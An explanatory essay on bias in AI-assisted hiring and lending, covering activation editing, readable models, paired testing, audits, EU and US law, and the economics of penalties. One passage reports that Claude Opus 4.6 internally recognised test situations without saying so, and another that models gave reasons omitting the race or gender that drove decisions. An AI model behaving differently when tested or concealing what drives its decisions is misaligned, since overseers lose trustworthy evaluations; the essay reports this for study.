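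The warnings appeared to work with simple prompts, where the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. Among 1,000 Black and 1,000 White candidates with the same CVs, an 11-point gap would mean 110 more interviews for the Black candidates.

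The gaps were hard to predict. Given a description of Meta, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt specified the top 10%. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models never mentioned race or gender in their stated reasons, even for 63 CVs where these changed one model's decision.

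Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four openly available models. For gender, the edit works like this:

1. Run the model on invented cases about men and women, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents gender. Rescale it so that highly variable activations do not dominate, and set its length to 1. Call the result u.
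3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move its activations along u to the midpoint.

If v is the list of activations for the CV, the edited version is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

In a small example with two neurons and no rescaling, the average activations are (3, 4) for women and (1.8, 2.4) for men. The direction between them is u = (0.6, 0.8). The women's average lies at 5 along this direction and the men's at 3, so b = 4. If a female candidate's activations are (5, 3), they lie at 5.4. The edit subtracts 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.16, 1.88) and moves them to 4. It would move a man's activations to 4 too. The edit doesn't change whatever the activations represent at right angles to u, which might include her experience.

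The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token. It brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, and usually below 1 point. When the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, the models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Hiding names, as Jobindex did, would not have removed that clue. The edit largely removed its effect, even though the researchers had found the direction for race from invented cases that did not involve these colleges.

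Most of the models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 points for the smallest. Average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. These measures do not assess whether the models chose better candidates.

This edit corrects a known bias without explaining any decision. It makes the signal for gender nearly the same for everyone, so how the model would have used that signal hardly matters. The researchers never had to find out why a description of Meta produced a gap. A rejected candidate would not learn why they were rejected, and the recruiter would be no better able to tell which recommendations were wrong.

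Someone must also name the bias before the edit can remove it. Karvonen and Marks covered only two racial groups and two genders, and their edit probably would not remove a bias against older or disabled candidates. It also would not correct a model trained to predict the wrong thing, such as the one that predicted the cost of healthcare instead of the need for it. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot access its activations, so it would depend on the supplier to make the edit. Karvonen and Marks did not test the edit on the three commercial models.

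### Using a model that people can read

A bank could avoid the difficulty of explaining large networks by not using them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that when the data come as a table of meaningful inputs, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences, yet it is about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial score in the *Loomis* case. One rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, so anyone who reads it can see that it treats men and women differently and can argue about whether it should.

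This argument is strong for lending, where most of the data fit in a table. The loan officer would get explanations that are true of the model, without LIME or SHAP. More importantly, the bank could find and delete the weight of −1 on women's colleges before the model had refused anyone. The bank can also measure how much accuracy it loses by using a readable model, by fitting a simple model and a complex one to the same records and comparing them on later loans. In the example with 200 applicants, each percentage point of accuracy equals two correct decisions.

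A readable model would not solve the other problems with explanations. Participants in the experiments by Goyal and Schoeffer had accurate explanations from simple models, but these did not help them correct the right cases. Every weight in the borrowing model is readable, but the model predicts interest instead of repayment. A linear score with 500 inputs would also be hard to read, even though each weight has a clear meaning.

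Recruiters would gain less, because CVs are mostly text. A language model could turn each CV into a table of facts, such as years of experience, and a simple score could then rank the candidates. Recruiters could check those facts against the CV, which is easier than checking a forecast. But the language model might describe the same experience more generously for some groups than for others, so the bias could enter the table before the readable score is applied.

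### Testing behaviour without an explanation

The other reply is to measure what the model does instead of asking how it works. Karvonen and Marks used paired tests to find the gaps in interview rates and to show that their edit had reduced them. A loan officer could use such a test to learn that a model favours one religion, or a recruiter to learn that a candidate's name changes the recommendation.

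However, a test supports conclusions only about conditions like those tested. An employer that had relied on the simple prompts would have approved models that showed large gaps once the prompt described a real company. Testing every combination of ten company descriptions, four warnings, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity would take 160 tests. With 1,600 pairs per test, enough to reliably detect shifts of about 4 or 5 points, the total would be 256,000 pairs. A single employer has a much easier task because it can test the exact prompt it uses and retest whenever it changes the wording.

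A model might also behave differently in a test than in real use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. They could not have found this from the output alone, so research on the insides of models is still needed alongside behavioural tests. Employers can reduce the risk by testing with applications that closely resemble real ones.

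Even a perfect test of the model as a whole would not explain an individual's score. OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, wanted to know what had gone into hers, and a table of approval rates by sex would not have told her. A lender that used a readable score could answer her and still run paired tests on it.

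## What an audit after harm can establish

Suppose one of the creditworthy women whom the bank refused complains to a regulator, and the regulator examines a year of the bank's loan decisions. This is an audit after harm. People also use "audit" for checks made at other times to answer different questions.

| Check | When it happens | What the examiner looks at | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Before the first real decision | Invented or old applications | Would the model favour one group? |
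| Monitoring in use | Continuously | Running totals of decisions | Has a gap opened up? |
| Explaining one decision | After a refusal | One applicant's file and score | Why did the bank refuse this person? |
| Audit after harm | After a complaint, lawsuit or injury | Many past decisions, and sometimes the model | Did the system wrong people, and how? |

An audit of many decisions may not settle the complaint that prompted it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a model can perform similarly for two groups and still discriminate against an individual, or harm a group without harming every member. The woman's complaint could therefore be valid even at a parity ratio of 1, or unfounded at 0.67.

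### Why an auditor can see what an officer cannot

The auditor's main advantage is the number of cases. If a bank approves a share p₁ of n men and a share p₂ of n women, the usual measure of how far the gap exceeds what chance would produce is

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

By convention, a z above about 2 counts as evidence of a real difference. With approval rates of 60% and 40%, z is about 0.9 for 10 people per group and about 4.1 for 200 per group. If a bank treated men and women alike and approved half of each, a gap of at least 20 points would appear about half the time in groups of 10, but less than one time in 10,000 in groups of 200. If 20 officers each handled 10 men and 10 women, together they would have seen all 400 applicants, but none would have had good evidence of a gap.

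A high z does not show what caused the gap, since the women may have asked for larger loans. The auditor can compare men and women with similar files, but has to choose which differences to allow for, and that choice can hide the bias. For example, the model that penalises women's colleges approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. No man went to a women's college, so an auditor who compares only people with similar education leaves out the 20 women who did. Among the rest, the model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The gap has halved, although the bank refused all 20 of the excluded women because of their college.

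### Records, tests and access to the model

Auditors rarely get everything they would like, and each kind of evidence has its own blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions and repayments | The size of the gap | Its cause, and which refused applicants would have repaid |
| Tests by outsiders | That changing an input changes the output | The effect of inputs nobody varied |
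| The model, its data and its documents | How a bias arose, and whether the bank knew | What officers did with the output |
| Logs of what officers saw and did | Whether officers followed the model | What they would have decided without it |

An auditor can learn more from repayment records than from approval rates. At the imaginary bank, 15 of the 60 men whom the model would approve fail to repay on time (25%), compared with 5 of the 40 women (12.5%). This suggests that women had to meet a higher standard. But z for this difference is only about 1.6, and the auditor would need about one and a half times as many applicants for it to reach 2. Default rates could also differ under a single standard if most of the women the bank approved were well above the cutoff and most of the men were just above it.

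An outsider who can only submit applications and read the results has what researchers call black-box access, which is enough to run paired tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves. In an audit after harm, that guarantee applies only to the version tested. If the bank has retrained its model since the refusal and kept no copy of the old one, the auditor is testing a different model from the one used in the refusal.

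Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more than the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. With that access alone, they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they choose. They also cannot separate the parts of a system. If a bank runs a model and then applies a rule that refuses anyone with a gap in employment, the auditor sees only the combined result. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those tests without correcting the underlying flaw.

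Casper and his co-authors describe two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine the model's weights and activations and retrain it. For example, if no classifier could tell an applicant's sex from the activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model ignores sex than any list of fair decisions. With "outside-the-box" access, auditors get the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

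For biased loan decisions, the documents may be more useful than the model's weights. Much of the case for white-box access concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, but a biased loan model goes wrong on ordinary applications. Large networks are also hard to interpret even with full access. Documents can show that a model predicts interest instead of repayment, or the cost of healthcare instead of the need for it. They can also show that the bank measured a gap between groups and did nothing. That matters in the United States, where a neutral lending criterion now breaks the federal credit rule only if the lender intended it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and approval rates alone are weak evidence of intent.

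Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses remotely without copying the model, or work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms.

### When a simple description is enough

A regulator may be unable to understand a complex model in full, even with the right to inspect it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what such a regulator should do. It could allow only models simple enough to read, or it could allow complex models and check a simple description of each, such as a linear score that approximates the model using a few inputs.

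Let f be the score the lender would choose and r the score the regulator would prefer. Let x·β be a linear score based on the few inputs x that the regulator can examine, with weights β, and let E be the average over applicants. If the two sides want different scores for the same population, then, with prediction quality measured by squared error, complex models are better for the regulator when

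min E[(f − r − x·β)²] < min E[(r − x·β)²]

where each side uses the weights that make the error smallest. In words, the regulator should allow complexity if its disagreement with the lender is easier to describe than the score it wants. Suppose they disagree only about women's colleges. One number captures the disagreement, while a good forecast of repayment might need hundreds of inputs. Banning complex models would then sacrifice accuracy to solve a problem that the regulator could solve by checking one number.

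But the description must include the right inputs. Most explanation methods select the inputs that best summarise a model's average behaviour. For the college model, that might be full-time work rather than attendance at a women's college, since only one applicant in ten went to one. Blattner and her co-authors prove that, in their setup, a regulator worried about a gap between groups should instead pick the inputs that best predict group membership. This "targeted" description would include attendance at a women's college.

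A test of the idea used about 300,000 American credit files, with 518 variables for each person. An unrestricted lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than applicants from racial or ethnic minorities. Requiring a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but checking a general description of it reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and checking a targeted description reduced it almost to zero.

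In these simulations, the lender always obeys the regulator's limits. The regulator also has to know which gap to look for, because a description targeted at race could miss a bias against women. The study measured approvals, so it doesn't show whether the extra loans went to people whom the model had misjudged. The regulator in the study acts before the lender uses its model, but an auditor could use a targeted description afterwards to find the inputs behind a gap. The model is still worth examining once loans have gone bad because, as Blattner and colleagues note, the results alone do not distinguish well between a bad choice and bad luck.

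### The model, the screen or the officer

If an officer followed biased advice, the fault may lie in the model, in the way the screen presented its output, or in the officer. Suppose the bank's final decisions have a gap of 20 points between men and women. Its model's recommendations had a gap of 16 points, and before the bank bought the model, its officers' decisions had a gap of 12. The auditor can calculate

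final gap = gap in recommendations + gap added by overrides

which gives 20 = 16 + 4 and puts most of the gap down to the model. Compared with the earlier period, however, the model's arrival added only 8 points. Both calculations are correct. The first shows what would remain if officers approved every recommendation, and the second shows what changed when the bank started using the model, provided that the applicants and everything else stayed much the same.

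The screen's layout can affect decisions even if the model and the officers stay the same. An officer who sees "refuse" in red before opening a file may read the file differently from one who sees a number afterwards. If the bank has changed the layout, the auditor can compare decisions before and after the change, but only if the logs record what officers saw. The logs should include the explanation exactly as shown, because one regenerated later may differ, since methods such as LIME use random samples.

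Responsibility for a single refusal is harder to establish. Huang and Grote observe that a person can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, and they exclude such cases by assuming fully automated decisions. When people decide, an experiment with invented files can at least estimate the probability that the model's recommendation led to a refusal. Suppose officers refuse 80% of files like the complainant's when the model recommends refusal, and 30% when it recommends approval. If the advice never pushes an officer the opposite way, about 30 of every 80 refusals that follow the model's advice would have happened anyway, and the other 50 depended on it. The chance that the recommendation made the difference in her case is then 50/80, or about 63%. The auditor would still have to show that the recommendation itself was biased. Without such evidence, the officer who signed the decision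 is easy to blame.

### What the law makes companies explain

Individual explanations can supply evidence for an audit. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was nevertheless good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires.

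In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the applicant can understand which of her data it used and how (case C-203/22; *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. SCHUFA had cited trade secrets when it refused to disclose its weights. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An authority may therefore obtain evidence that the applicant never sees.

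Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must tell the person what part the AI played and what the decision was mainly based on. This could help with attribution, because the article also covers decisions that are only partly automated. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. That rule has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). It lets consumers ask for an explanation, human intervention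 and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

Under Regulation B, the federal credit regulation, US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice with the principal reasons for the refusal or instructions for getting them. A statement that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough.

One notice gives an applicant little evidence of bias, but an auditor can collect many. With the college model, 20 of the 60 refused women should receive notices that list their college as a reason, and none of the 40 refused men should, so the auditor would see the pattern at once. With the model that predicts interest, the notices would list low past borrowing, and even a large collection of them would not look suspicious.

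### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Several papers from 2026 cast doubt on whether standard explanations give people enough to overturn a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König examine counterfactual explanations, LIME, and Anchors, which finds a set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases. They prove that an explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition may show only that the model is wrong about somebody similar.

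Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve a rejected applicant's chances of approval, which seems absurd. The bank approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is above 60%. The model estimates hers at 50% for a loan of $12,000 and 57% for $13,000, while the true figures are 58% and 55%. The model does have the relationship backwards, but both true figures are below 60%, so the refusal was correct under the bank's own rule.

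Freiesleben and his co-authors propose three better kinds of evidence. The applicant might prove that the bank had wrong data about her and that the model would have approved her with the right data. She might offer relevant facts that the model did not consider, such as a new employment contract. Or the bank could train many equally good models and report how often they disagree about her. If 70 of 100 models refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

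The third kind of evidence is poor at revealing bias. If the bank trained all 100 models on the same discriminatory records, they could all penalise women's colleges and all recommend refusing her. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that data can reflect discrimination but deliberately leave that problem to other work.

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about audits for discrimination. They separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough to start a review. More evidence is needed when a decision relies on a proxy for a protected trait. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on a personality test that employers used to screen candidates. Besides knowing that a better result would have got him an interview, he had to connect the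 result to his illness and show that the illness did not matter for the job.

The applicant may also never see the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. Ruling out discrimination requires testing combinations of changes, and five yes-or-no attributes can be changed in 31 combinations. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one, such as an extra year of experience. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. Unlimited questions could expose other people's data or allow someone to reconstruct the model.

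Górski calls explanations that satisfy the law but don't help the consumer a "regulatory fiction", and wants lenders to justify their decisions by legal and social standards as well. An accurate account of how the model that predicts interest makes its calculations would not reveal the mistake. Górski's proposal would help because a bank asked to justify refusing a reliable borrower would have to defend the choice to predict interest.

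### Audits that begin with complaints

Explanations might also reduce the number of complaints. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives their average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale:

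| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Participants who received explanations also trusted the process more, mainly because they felt the court had treated them with respect. This fits an earlier paper, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia), which found that people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the difference.

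Fewer appeals are welcome if the rulings are right. But if explanations discourage people with good grounds for appeal as much as those without, they also hide mistakes. The press release does not report a comparison between correct and incorrect rulings. The participants only imagined losing a case, so the study measured intentions to appeal rather than actual appeals. Field evidence is also missing, as the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases in the UK justice system had involved AI.

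Reassuring explanations could weaken an audit that depends on complaints, even if they deter only some people from complaining. Suppose each of the 15 creditworthy women the bank refused has an independent 10% chance of complaining. The chance of at least one complaint is 79%. If a reassuring explanation halves each woman's chance to 5%, that falls to 54%. These rates are invented, but the problem is realistic, because a woman who reads that her loan was too large has no reason to suspect that the bank treats men differently.

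Once a complaint arrives, the auditor should examine all the bank's decisions if possible, or a random sample of them, because people who complain may differ from those who don't. A regulator could also inspect some banks at random without waiting for a complaint, as tax authorities do with tax returns.

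## Whether audits after harm deter or only punish

If an audit establishes that the bank wrongly refused 15 creditworthy women, the bank may compensate them or repair the model so that later applicants get a fair score. A regulator may fine the bank as retribution, because it did wrong and deserves punishment. Chan's participants acted on this motive when they paid to cut the bonuses of people who had profited from biased advice.

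Deterrence acts before harm occurs, mostly at banks other than the one investigated. A lender that no regulator has investigated tests its model because it has seen what an investigation can cost another bank. One fine can serve several of these purposes, but the fifth premise of the case for explanations depends on deterrence.

### When a penalty makes care worthwhile

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The same reasoning applies to a bank that might harm people through carelessness. Let h be the chance that its model harms a group of applicants, p the chance that someone finds the harm and the bank is sanctioned, and F the penalty. The bank then expects to lose h × p × F. If it spends c on care, such as testing the model, and this lowers h by d, care pays when

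p × F × d > c

With a penalty of $2 million and care that costs $50,000, the results are:

| Fall in the chance of harm (d) | Chance of a sanction (p) | Average penalty avoided | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | $40,000 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | $80,000 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | $4,000 | No |

In the last row, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million for care to save more than it costs. Lawmakers can raise F, and regulators can raise p by investigating more, but d depends on how well anyone can find and remove bias before the model goes into use.

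If nobody can find the bias beforehand, d is close to zero and no realistic penalty makes care worthwhile, but a penalty can still lead a bank to stop using the model. If the model has an even chance of causing harm, a $25 million penalty with a p of 0.10 costs the bank $1.25 million on average. A bank that saves only $500,000 by using the model would do better to drop it. A bank that kept the model would be punished if caught, but the penalty would not make it more careful. When a bank drops the model, applicants gain only if the officers who replace it are less biased than it was.

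Some kinds of care work much better than others. Explanations on the officer's screen have a low d if officers who read them are no better at picking out the wrong refusals. Changing what the American healthcare algorithm predicted removed most of its bias. A well-informed bank that feared a penalty would spend its $50,000 on comparing groups and checking the prediction target before it bought better charts. But the bank acts on its own estimates, and if its managers are sure that the model is fair, they will expect care to prevent no harm.

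Compensation alone can be too small to deter. If each of the 15 women lost $20,000, the total harm is $300,000, and care with a d of 0.4 prevents $120,000 of it on average. Society therefore gains if the bank spends $50,000 on care. But a bank that pays only compensation, and only one time in ten, saves an average of $12,000 by taking care. The penalty would have to be ten times the harm, or $3 million, for the bank's savings to match the harm that care prevents.

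In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares liability after harm with rules that apply beforehand. He lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A bank usually knows its model better than a regulator does, which favours liability. Two other points favour rules: women who don't know why the bank refused them rarely sue, and a software vendor with $3 million in assets cannot pay a $25 million penalty. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither approach alone achieves the right level of care and that using both is generally better.

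### Companies named in an audit

The best-known evidence about AI audits concerns software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2018, an audit called Gender Shades named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ and published their software's error rates, which were all highest for women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software and also tested software from Amazon and Kairos.

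The named companies released updates within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. In the second test, Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%.

The named companies updated their products after the audit had found the fault, so the updates were repairs. They show that bad publicity can lead a company to fix its product without a fine. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, are closer to a test of deterrence. Both could have read about that audit and run a similar test on their own products, yet large disparities remained. This suggests that the audit's effect was largely limited to the companies it named.

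The comparison has weaknesses. It covered only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which ones to name. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, so Raji and Buolamwini could not tell whether those two had improved. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so the named companies knew what they had to get right. This bias was also unusually easy to find and repair. Any customer could submit photographs and check the answers, whereas a bank cannot check most of its refusals because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

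### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year. Employers must also publish the parity ratios by sex and race and tell candidates that they use the tool. The penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require an employer to repair a biased tool, so it relies on publicity, other discrimination laws and applicants' choices to pressure employers.

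For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted 18 published audits, including two that employers later pointed out, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer can skip the audit by saying that its recruiters use the same software only as a guide, and outsiders cannot check whether that is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders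 can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many break the law.

Only 9 of the 386 published parity ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have a reason to hide them, since a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue.

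New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department depended on complaints to learn about violations, but the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made.

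If all 17 problems were real, the department found about 6% of them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, though the law is unclear about what counts as one violation. At a 6% chance of a sanction, that maximum would cost an employer only about $32,000 a year on average, and most employers were never checked. A $50,000 audit would cost more than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the chance of a sanction may rise.

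The law's early record is therefore a poor test of well-enforced penalties. In its one clear example of changed behaviour, an employer reduced its use of models instead of taking more care with them. It told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere.

### Inspections and lawsuits outside AI

Research on workplace safety and employment discrimination has better data on enforcement, although it is not about AI. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The team found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

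This is strong evidence that an inspection improves the workplace that receives it. It is weaker evidence about deterrence elsewhere, because the uninspected firms knew that inspectors might come to them too. If that prospect had already made them safer, the comparison would not show it. The inspectors also came without waiting for an injury, and many of the hazards they look for, such as a missing guard on a saw, are easy to see, unlike a model's penalty for women's colleges.

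In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) compared how lawsuits and compliance reviews affected the proportion of women and Black people in management. In a compliance review, federal officials examine a government contractor's employment practices. The reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than the lawsuits. Kalev and Dobbin's explanation is that reviews change an organisation's routines, while lawsuits only make discrimination more expensive.

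Nobody assigned the reviews and lawsuits at random, so the employers that faced them may have differed from others in other ways. Lawsuits can also work, and greater diversity has often followed them at large employers. But if the explanation is right, a regulator that requires a bank to calculate its parity ratio every quarter may achieve more than one that fines the bank and doesn't follow up. Like the safety study, this research mainly concerns organisations that officials or plaintiffs had already targeted, not those that saw it happen to others.

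### Enforcement in late 2026

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, shows how uncertain sanctions still are. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, and the case now includes claims about race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

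On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for the proposed claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from almost 500 that had not. The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

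These are one side's arguments, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminates. It is scheduled to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford to. If Workday loses, it could face damages large enough for every vendor to notice.

Delay also weakens deterrence. If the bank could earn 10% a year on its money, a $2 million penalty due in five years would cost it $1.24 million in today's terms. With a d of 0.4 and a p of 0.10, the average penalty avoided falls from $80,000 to just under $50,000, which is less than the cost of taking care.

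The known settlements are small next to the penalties in the harder examples. *Null Compliance* notes that the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias in 2023, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The employer, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest failed to test for such effects. That case closely resembles the imaginary bank's penalty for women's colleges, and a test could have found the problem beforehand.

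Federal agencies have meanwhile become less likely to bring disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority, and the federal credit rule no longer covers disparate impact. Most biased models probably result from carelessness rather than intent, so these changes lower p for harms that care could prevent. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the federal employment statute, and states can apply their own laws. Employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

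Colorado has moved from prevention towards disclosure. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), including the risk management and impact assessments that businesses criticised (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). A federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement in April 2026, and the legislature replaced it in May, before it took effect.

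The new law applies from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must tell people when it uses a model to help make an important decision about them, explain the model's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and keep records for at least three years. People can ask for a human review. The attorney general enforces these duties and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action.

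A company that can correct its first violation without a penalty has little financial reason to prevent it. Colorado has also set aside little money for enforcement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* provides $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs less than half of one full-time employee. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), who quotes this promise in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that it is too vague for companies to plan around.

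Colorado's correction period does not cover discrimination itself, which remains illegal under older state laws. The new notices could help rejected applicants discover that a model was involved, and the new records could preserve the evidence. Both could make lawsuits under the older laws easier to win, which may increase deterrence.

### Reasons not to look for bias

Liability could make companies less willing to test their models, because a test that finds bias is also evidence of past harm. *Null Compliance* calls this avoidance "deliberate ignorance". The companies' motive is similar to that of Chan's participants, who avoided explanations when they had money at stake, but a company's legal department may recommend avoiding tests as a policy.

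A bank that has used its model for several years might face a 5% chance of a $2 million penalty for past refusals. A test report showing bias would raise that chance to 20%, adding $300,000 to the expected penalty. The test might also prevent future harm, but with a d of 0.4 that saves only $40,000, so the bank is better off not testing. A rule that punishes only intentional discrimination strengthens the incentive not to test, since a bank that knew about a gap and kept the model looks more culpable than one that never checked.

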